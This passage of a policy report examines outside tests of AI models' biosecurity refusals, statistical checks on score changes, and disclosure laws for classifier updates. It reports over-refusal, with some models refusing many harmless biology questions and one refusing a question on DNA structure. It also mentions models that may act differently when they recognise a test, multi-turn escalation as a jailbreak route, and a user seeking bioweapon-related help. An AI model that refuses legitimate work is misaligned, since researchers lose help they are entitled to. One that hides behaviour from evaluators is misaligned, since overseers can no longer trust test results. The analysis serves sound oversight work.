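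*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this kind, found that GPT-4 was less willing to answer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers also fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. When asked to work through the problem step by step, the June version mostly did not, and it called almost every number composite. The lower score was therefore weak evidence of what the model knew, and a change in a refusal score can be just as easy to misread.

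OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date and kept both available, so Chen and colleagues could test them side by side. Changes to safety classifiers are harder to study because outsiders can't test an old classifier once the developer has replaced it. They can measure the effect only if someone tested the model before the change.

### The BioTIER benchmark

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, created BioTIER to measure how often models answer dangerous biology questions and how often they refuse harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. Experts reviewed each prompt in three rounds and had to agree on it before it was included.

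| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer, in SecureBio's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
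| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions that border on risky topics | Everyone |

The first two tiers contain 398 prompts that a model should refuse when a member of the public asks. A model's refusal score is the share of these prompts it refuses, and its answer score is the share of the 144 Related Biology prompts it answers. Both scores are necessary because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal score but be useless to a biologist.

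Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 are deliberately about subjects close to the boundary, such as the life cycles of viruses or the history of bioweapons programmes. Ordinary users probably ask about these subjects much less often. A model with an answer score of 40% therefore doesn't necessarily refuse 60% of everyday biology questions.

SecureBio sends each prompt to a model ten times, without follow-up questions. If the developer's API returns a code showing that the request was blocked, SecureBio counts that as a refusal. If the model returns text, three smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on whether it contains the substance of what the user asked for. An answer with warnings still counts as an answer, but general information in place of the requested details counts as a refusal. The three smaller models agreed on about 96% of the replies they graded.

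If a model's reply is empty, the judges examine its reasoning, if SecureBio can recover it. If there is no reasoning either, SecureBio records a refusal. A technical fault could therefore be counted as a refusal, although the testing software retries failed requests.

Between April and June 2026, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development. According to Marshall and colleagues, the funders had no say in the prompts, the grading or the analysis.

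### The repeat test of July 2026

On 2 July, SecureBio retested four of the models with the same prompts and grading. The refusal score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. It had stayed at 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. SecureBio had first tested Opus 4.8 on 28 May, more than two weeks after the other three, so Anthropic had less time to change anything.

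API blocks accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Google therefore seems to have added a filter outside the model or made an existing one much stricter. The model itself may have been as cautious as before, because an API block stops a request before the model's own refusal can appear.

The answer scores of all four models changed by about two points at most. For Gemini, this suggests that Google blocked many more dangerous requests without blocking noticeably more harmless ones. The result is limited to these 144 prompts, but it is evidence that stricter safeguards need not greatly inconvenience legitimate users.

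SecureBio inferred these changes from its own results and cites no announcement from Google, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI's release notes don't mention a change either, though any of the three companies could have described one elsewhere. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio's post introducing the benchmark, says that Google's update to its mental health safeguards made headlines and that SecureBio also detected the change to biology. The post names GPT-5.5 Pro as the OpenAI model whose score fell, but the paper lists a second test date only for GPT-5.5.

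SecureBio tested twice, seven weeks apart, so it could not date the changes precisely. Google could have introduced its new blocks on any day between 11 May and 2 July, all at once or in stages.

### Regular tracking since October 2026

SecureBio has run BioTIER regularly since 6 October. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published on 12 November, includes readings up to 5 and 6 November. Most models had been steady, but two had changed.

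Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%, and its answer score rose slightly. SecureBio traced the changes in both models to the number of API blocks.

Opus 5.5 answered many more of the harmless prompts with almost no loss of protection on the test, which is what a developer would hope to see after improving a classifier. The Grok result is harder to defend as a correction of over-refusal, because Grok 4.7 was already answering about 97% of the harmless prompts. xAI might have wanted to help scientists with dual-use research, but SecureBio counts requests for such help among those a public model should refuse.

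Anthropic gave partial notice of its change afterwards, in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November. It wrote that since releasing Fable 5.1 it had "continued to reduce false positives for our safety classifiers". SecureBio considers its Opus 5.5 result consistent with this statement. The sentence SecureBio quotes doesn't date the change or name Opus 5.5, but SecureBio's readings place the change within a single week. SecureBio's post cites no statement from xAI about Grok 4.7.

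The share of harmless prompts that Opus 5.5 refused fell from 62.7% to 43.3%, a relative drop of about 31%. Anthropic reported a similar drop, about 40%, in biology blocks with Fable 5.2, but that figure covers a different model and different questions. Anthropic also reported that an earlier update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by 85%. SecureBio's regular runs can't be used to check that figure because they began two months after the update.

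### Whether the changes could be chance

A score based on 144 prompts is an estimate, because a different set of harmless questions would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a score *p* on *n* prompts. For scores of 37.3% and 56.7% on 144 prompts, the standard errors are 4.0 and 4.1 percentage points.

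The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(4.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points. Opus 5.5's answer score rose by 19.4 points, 3.4 times that standard error. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur roughly once in a thousand comparisons. The table shows the same calculation for the other models, using 398 prompts for the refusal scores.

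| Model | Score | Change in points | Standard error of the difference | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refusal | +28.0 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Refusal | −14.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Refusal | −12.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refusal | +0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refusal | About −8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer | +19.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

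Researchers often treat a change of more than two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. That threshold is too low for a tracker that makes many comparisons. If SecureBio compared 50 models every week, it would make 2,600 comparisons a year, and about 130 of them (5%) would pass the threshold by chance. Even with a stricter threshold that only one comparison in a thousand passed by chance, it could expect two or three false alarms a year.

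However, the calculation exaggerates the role of chance because it treats the two readings as if SecureBio had picked new prompts each time, when it reused the same ones. A prompt that is unusually likely to trigger a classifier appears in both tests, so luck in choosing the prompts largely cancels out.

The remaining source of random variation is the model's inconsistency from one run to the next. If SecureBio again ran each prompt ten times, each measurement of Opus 5.5 is based on 1,440 replies. Even if every reply had been a coin toss, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. The jump was more than ten times that, so random variation between replies is not a plausible explanation.

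Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used repeated prompts more directly in another benchmark, *RefusalBench*. They sent 141 protein-design prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus and counted only the cases in which two versions disagreed. If two versions are equally strict, each should be the one that refused in about half of these cases. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three of 703 matched trials changed from an answer to a refusal and three changed the other way. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed to a refusal and one changed to an answer.

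This comparison left almost no doubt that Opus 4.7 was stricter. It refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 33.3% for the earlier version, which already refused every dual-use prompt. SecureBio could publish the same two counts for each pair of readings, without revealing any prompts, so that readers could check whether a change was real.

A fault in the test can also look like a change in the model. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind RefusalBench, had to replace two of its three judge models when the originals became unavailable. A new judge might score the same reply differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that a judge's biases cancel out if the same judge is used before and after.

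A change of judges couldn't explain the jump for Opus 5.5, because SecureBio traced it to API blocks, which software recognises by their code. A temporary fault in Anthropic's classifier may still have caused it, since SecureBio's post reports only one reading at the higher level. More readings near 57% would make a fault much less likely.

### Evidence from other outside tests

BioTIER prompts mostly state what the user wants, but a dangerous request can also be hidden in an attached file. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can open files. The researchers wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, then ran each task three times with each of 16 combinations of model and software.

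The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards reacted to the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. A high BioTIER refusal score may therefore offer little reassurance about dangers concealed in data.

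A later retest suggests that one model changed after its release. LatchBio, a company that helped create BioSecBench-Refusal, found that the version of Grok 4.6 then available did significantly better than versions it had tested earlier. The newer version was the only model to both refuse more than half of the hazardous tasks and complete more than half of the routine ones, whichever software LatchBio used.

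Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, but SecureBio attributed the drop in Grok 4.7's refusal score to fewer API blocks. Users could not assume that xAI's safeguards worked the same way from one version to the next. LatchBio does not say when the improved version replaced the earlier ones, so users can't tell which of their results it affects.

Scientists also run small comparisons. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four models that anyone can download answered. The experiment cost $4.59.

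This single refusal can't establish a trend, but it is consistent with SecureBio's finding a month later that Opus 5.5 was refusing more than half of SecureBio's harmless questions. Constantinides and Quick also complain that a single release blocked questions erratically. They say that Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. They would have had to repeat both questions many times to tell whether this was inconsistency or a change of policy.

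Other researchers compare successive models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. The study put refusals in the least harmful category, so a model could get a better safety rating just by refusing more. SecureBio avoids this by reporting the answer score separately.

### What outsiders cannot learn from the tests

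When SecureBio sees more API blocks, it can tell that the change is probably in a filter and not in the model. Only the developer can say whether it retrained a classifier, moved its threshold, or made a mistake, and whether the change was intentional. The drop in GPT-5.5's refusal score would look the same whether OpenAI had decided to help virologists or had accidentally switched off part of a safeguard.

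Results from an API may not apply to the apps that most people use. BioTIER would count a block on Fable 5 as a refusal, even though users of Claude's apps can still get an answer through fallback. Apps also give a model background instructions, which can change how often it refuses. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of instructions on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. An outsider who rewrote the instructions between two tests could easily mistake the effect for a policy change.

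BioTIER consists of single questions in English, with no jailbreaks. An attacker could work from an innocent question towards a dangerous one over many messages, and a classifier update might make this easier without changing the BioTIER score. The benchmark covers toxins but not chemistry as a whole, which SecureBio plans to add. It therefore cannot show whether Anthropic loosened its restrictions on ordinary chemistry in August 2026.

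Test settings can also hide changes. SecureBio tests models at the highest reasoning setting available to the public, or with a generous allowance for reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that harmful training changed a model's direct answers, but that a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning hid most of the change. SecureBio's tests could therefore miss behaviour that users see when they shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

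Real danger is the hardest thing to infer. SecureBio records whether a reply contains what the user asked for, but not whether the information is correct or good enough to act on. Marshall and colleagues describe the score as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of how much a reply would help someone. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent.

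The effect of a weaker safeguard also depends on what other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks a public model should refuse, so an attacker for whom an older model is good enough gains little when Grok 4.7 starts answering more of them. An attacker who needs the most capable model might gain more, but BioTIER scores don't measure how much.

### Why most prompts stay private

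SecureBio gives its full prompt set only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. The dangerous prompts reflect what experts think an attacker would want to know, and publishing them with each model's results would also show which models answer them. Marshall and colleagues found one high-risk theme in which most models answered every prompt, and they withheld its name for safety.

Keeping the prompts secret also protects the measurement, because a developer that had them could train its classifier to block those exact questions. Its score would then rise even if the classifier still missed similar questions worded differently. SecureBio withholds some additional prompts to check for this. If a model does much better on the shared prompts than on the withheld ones, its developer probably trained on the shared set, or the prompts leaked.

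The drawback is that most readers have to trust SecureBio's judgement about which questions are dangerous and which replies count as answers. Critics of Anthropic's private weapons tests made a similar complaint. SecureBio reduces the problem by publishing its list of themes, its grading rules and several example prompts. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that public reports on biological benchmarks include one example question.

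The safety argument for keeping prompts private is much weaker for the 144 harmless ones, because SecureBio believes every model should answer them. Publishing all of them would let developers train on them, but SecureBio could release some each year and write replacements. Biologists could then judge whether the questions resemble their own work, and run them on the apps and cloud services SecureBio does not test.

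## What the law requires developers to publish

Outside tests can show that a model has started refusing more or fewer questions, but only the developer can explain why. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what developers of the most powerful models must disclose. The main requirements cover a developer's safety framework and its release of new models. A developer that retrains a safety classifier between releases without editing a published policy probably doesn't have to tell the public under any of these laws, though in the EU it may have to tell a regulator.

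### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable general models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers can meet these duties. Signing the Code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

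Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer must write a framework that divides risks into tiers and describes, at a high level, the safeguards each tier would need. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer must justify it. The Code doesn't require a similar estimate of when a developer will relax a safeguard that blocks too much.

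Each time a developer updates its framework, it must write a change log, with a version number and date, that explains how and why the framework changed. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, unredacted access to the new text within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office has to respect confidentiality, so a developer can show it details that would be unsafe to publish.

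Developers must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents, near misses, and safeguards that have become or are likely to become "materially less effective". Developers must also repeat their full risk assessment of a model when certain conditions arise after its release, and tell the AI Office what measures they have taken.

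The Code addresses over-refusal only in its recitals, the introductory statements that guide how people interpret the rest. One recital encourages targeted safeguards and gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". According to the recital, targeted safeguards take more work than less targeted ones. A biologist could cite this passage when complaining about a broad classifier, but it does not require a developer to answer any particular question.

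A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires providers of intermediary services to inform their users of any significant change to their terms and conditions. Legislators designed the Act for services that carry, store or search other people's information, and a chatbot that writes its own answers does not fit that description well. A chatbot that also searches the web or hosts material that users share fits it better, so the rule may apply to some features of a product and not to others.

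Even where the Act applies, the duty concerns the terms, and a developer can retrain a classifier without changing them. This is somewhat arguable, because the terms must describe the automated tools that a service uses to moderate what its users provide, and a large enough change to a classifier could make that description wrong.

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which are developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

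The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count, unless the other source is also an AI model. Answering or refusing a question about caterpillars is therefore well outside the law's scope.

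A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require advance notice, so a company could apply new criteria for up to a month before publishing them. Anthropic's 2024 framework was stricter, since the company promised to publish changes before they took effect.

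A second duty is to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information satisfies the requirement.

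The statute does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own test for when a changed model needs a new report. The developer must describe that test in its framework.

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This seems sensible for biology, because a company could black out the list of pathogens in a risk assessment but would still have to say that it had removed such a list.

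Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

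### New York and Illinois

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template. Both laws have the same thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million, 30-day rule, transparency reports and grounds for redaction.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires slightly more than California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California requires a description only of how the developer "approaches" each topic. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports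 that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. That office may be able to clarify terms such as "substantially modified", which California leaves each company to interpret.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further by requiring audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

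The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

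The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This matters because an auditor can look at records that a company never meant to publish. But the Act doesn't define "internal controls", as DLA Piper (2026) notes, so it is unclear how closely an auditor must examine something like the sign-off for a new classifier.

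Illinois officials may also see less than the auditor does. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report, and the same redactions apply when officials ask for access to it. Another clause protects unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which implies that legislators expected officials to have some, but the text contains no explanation of how they would get them.

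| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply | From August 2025 | From January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| After a change to the framework | AI Office gets the new text within 5 business days | Public gets material changes within 30 days | As in California | As in California |
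| Reasons for the change | In the change log | In a published justification | As in California | As in California |
| With a new model | Full risk assessment before release, reported to the AI Office | Public transparency report by the day of release | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| What the developer may withhold | Nothing in the framework from the AI Office | Details that would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | As in California | As in California, including in the published audit report |

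The states have acted partly because Congress has not. According to the Springfield Business Journal, Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling". A federal law could change the state requirements. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Illinois lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own if those rules also require independent audits.

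The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to disclose a change to a classifier and is unlikely to qualify as a substitute in Illinois.

### A classifier that blocks far less

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code retrains its biology classifier to block far fewer requests, without editing any published policy or releasing a new model. Anthropic made a very similar change in August 2026 but chose to announce it the next day.

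The three state laws require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it substantially modifies its model. The developer probably hasn't done that here, because the large model behind the classifier is unchanged. The laws also define a frontier model by the computing power used to train and modify it, which suggests that legislators were thinking about the model itself.

A critic could reply that the public never uses the model without its safeguards, so a model that has stopped refusing is a very different product for someone who wants help with a dangerous virus. The state laws don't require developers to count major changes to safeguards as substantial modifications, but a developer could accept the critic's argument and do so in its own framework.

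The critic's stronger argument is that the rulebook Anthropic uses to train its biology classifier is part of its framework. The laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the rulebook rather well. If it is part of the framework, rewriting it could be a material modification, which would require the developer to publish and justify the new version within 30 days.

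On this reading, if the rulebook were part of the framework, the developer should have published it from the start, with redactions. But California requires a description of how a company approaches applying safeguards, which suggests a summary of principles rather than each classifier's working rules. A court would probably side with the developer. The critic's chances look slightly better in New York, where the description must be "in detail".

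The developer could still break the law by weakening its protection. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Anthropic, for example, has promised that its measures against known weapons will not become less robust over time. If a new classifier were much easier to defeat, Anthropic might be in breach.

However, developers do not have to report a breach of this kind to anyone. California's attorney general would have to learn about it another way, perhaps from an employee. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks who report a violation to the attorney general. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might find the breach, but only during the annual audit.

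All three states also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that loosened its biology safeguards and then announced that they were unchanged would be taking a serious legal risk. It is less clear how the laws treat a system card statement that was accurate when published but became wrong after a later update. The laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and they don't explicitly require a company to correct a statement that has gone out of date.

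In the EU, whether a developer must report a new classifier depends on whether it protects less well than the old one. If it blocks fewer harmless requests but catches as many dangerous ones, the developer has little reason to think its framework inadequate and may have nothing to report. If the safeguards have become materially less effective, the developer must reassess the framework and then give the AI Office any updated text within five business days. The change might also call for a new risk assessment of the model, through which the AI Office could learn of it.

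The developer runs the tests that show whether protection has fallen, so much depends on its own judgement. A company that tested its new classifier on only a few harmful requests could honestly conclude that nothing had changed.

### A sudden tightening

Suppose the same developer starts blocking far more biology requests overnight. SecureBio's tests suggest that Google did something like this with Gemini 3.1 Pro in mid-2026.

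The argument for a duty to publish is weaker when a developer adds blocks than when it loosens them. Extra blocks would normally reduce catastrophic risk, so adding them is unlikely to breach the developer's framework. The developer also has not modified the underlying model. If a vaccine laboratory could no longer get half the answers it used to get, the state laws would give it no right to a notice, an explanation or an appeal. Nor would they require the developer to record how often it blocks harmless requests.

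If a developer tightens its refusals because it has discovered that its model is more dangerous than it thought, that discovery might oblige it to update the AI Office, even though the new blocks were meant to fix the problem. The EU Code treats a material change in a model's capabilities as a ground for reassessing the framework. The discovery of a serious jailbreak could also qualify.

SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but not when they reassess it months later. The public could learn about evidence discovered after release only when the developer released its next model or changed its framework.

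The state laws have another gap for accidents. If an engineer switched off part of a biology classifier by mistake and restored it a week later, this would probably not count as a critical safety incident. For dangerous answers, the definition requires catastrophic harm that has already happened. The EU Code also covers near misses if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable.

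| | Classifier loosened | Classifier tightened |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly the AI Office, if protection has become materially weaker | Possibly the AI Office, because of the discovery behind the change |
| EU Digital Services Act | Probably nobody, unless the terms change | Probably nobody, unless the terms change |
| California | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably nobody, with slightly more room for argument | Probably nobody |
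| Illinois, from 2028 | Nobody at the time, but an auditor may see it later | Nobody at the time, but an auditor may see it later |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty |

### Enforcement

Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. New York's law was not yet in force in November 2026, and Illinois's framework and audit duties would not take effect for more than a year. The EU's rules had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute.

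The Commission's power to request information could matter more for classifiers than any of the publication duties. It could ask a developer what it changed and how it tested the result, even if the developer did not have to volunteer this. Scientists would benefit only indirectly, because the answer would go to the Commission and not to users.

Penalties in the United States are modest. In California, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that legislators cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois chose the same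 lower figures and ruled out private lawsuits under its Act.

A company that has publicly committed to safety may fear the embarrassment of a case more than the fine. But the attorney general can bring a case only after finding a violation, and few people outside the company are able to notice one.

### How detailed the duties should be

These duties are arguably too coarse, because they apply to documents that rarely change and not to classifiers, which may change in any week. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 started answering far more harmless biology questions within a single week. None of the state laws would have required Anthropic to tell its customers about an equally large change in the other direction.

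Audits may come too late to help with this. If a developer retrained its classifier on 1 February 2028 and received its audit report on 1 December, it could wait until 31 December to publish a redacted copy. Readers would then learn about a serious problem 11 months after it began, and only if the auditor had found it.

Legislators had reasons for keeping the rules general. An analysis for the California State Assembly described an earlier draft of SB 53 as taking a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. In the law's findings, legislators also said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under the EU Code, the level of detail in a developer's reports similarly depends on the size of the risk.

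The main worry about more detailed duties is that they would slow urgent fixes. If a developer discovers that a new jailbreak defeats its biology classifier, it should be able to deploy a better classifier within a day. A rule that required a week's notice would leave the model exposed for that week and alert attackers to the weakness. Developers might also respond to a heavy reporting burden by saving small improvements for one large update, which would keep harmless questions blocked for longer.

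This objection is strong against rules that require notice or approval in advance, but much weaker against a duty to report a change afterwards. A developer that had to describe a major classifier update within 30 days could still deploy it immediately. Existing laws already handle urgent matters by allowing developers to report afterwards. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and all three states allow 30 days to publish a revised framework.

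Deciding which updates count as major would be harder. A rule that applied whenever the number of blocked requests fell by half would have covered Anthropic's August update, but it would miss a classifier that blocked as many requests as before while letting more dangerous ones through. The EU's test is whether safeguards have become materially less effective, which is aimed at this more serious problem. But the Code's rules on updating a framework do not set a minimum number of harmful requests that a developer must use to test a new classifier.

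## Which criteria and timelines outsiders can reasonably ask for

The law leaves most classifier changes to the developer's discretion, so scientists who want to know more about them have to ask. They could ask what would lead a developer to tighten or loosen its refusals, which subjects the refusals cover, and what the error rates were before and after a change. They could also ask for the date a change takes effect, advance notice, a date for the next review, a response time for access applications, and a way to appeal.

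Publishing most of this would take a large developer little effort. The main argument against doing so is that it could show an attacker where the refusal boundary lies, and that argument is much stronger for some details than for others.

### The risk of helping an attacker

People seeking dangerous help adapt to refusals. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a case from May 2026. A user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models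 through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

If Anthropic published its classifier's full rulebook, this user could search it for an exemption and reword the application to fit. A list of test prompts with each model's results would help them even more.

Subject categories, overall error rates and dates reveal far less. The user in the chikungunya case learned from the refusal that this particular request was not allowed, which is more than anyone could learn from a public statement that Claude blocks some virology. An attacker can find much of the boundary by trying questions, but each attempt costs money and leaves a record that the developer can investigate. A sensible test is therefore whether publishing a detail would let an attacker skip questions that might expose them. Publishing the rulebook or the prompts would do that, but a category such as "virology" or a date such as "6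 August" would hardly help.

This reply gets weaker as the published details get finer. If a developer published separate false negative rates for 20 topics every month, an attacker could pick the topic with the highest rate. Leong reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks the main danger is incremental, specialised help, because people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. Someone collecting help in small pieces would benefit most from separate rates for each topic, so developers should publish rates that combine many topics.

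### What each request would involve

| Request | Who needs it most | Cost to the developer | Help to someone who intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for tightening | Safety researchers, laboratories that depend on a model | Less freedom to judge each case | Low, unless the condition describes a dangerous method |
| Conditions for loosening | Scientists whose questions are blocked | Pressure to loosen once a classifier passes | Low |
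| Topic categories | Teachers, doctors, companies choosing a model | Keeping the list current | Low for whole subjects, high for specific techniques |
| Error rates before and after | Regulators, outside testers, scientists | Specialists to write and check test requests | Some, if false negative rates are precise |
| Date of effect | Anyone comparing results over time | Almost none | Low |
| Advance notice | Laboratories, outside testers | A delay before the change | High before a tightening, low before a loosening |
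| Date of the next review | Scientists deciding whether to wait | Staff time | Low |
| Response time for access | Small laboratories, researchers on short grants | Enough reviewers to meet it | Low |
| Route of appeal | Rejected applicants, users with repeated false positives | Staff time, possibly a lot | Some, if the replies give detailed reasons |

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show why it would be useful for developers to state what results would lead them to tighten their refusal policies. In one exercise, teams wrote reports with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model did not reach the company's CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision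 but asked what higher number would have changed it.

Anthropic could name a score, such as 6 out of 10 for feasibility, above which it would expect to tighten its safeguards. If the score alone settled the decision, a poor measure could lead to the wrong one. To avoid this, Anthropic could commit to publishing its reasons whenever a model exceeded the score and it chose not to tighten them. It already explains some decisions afterwards. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that field.

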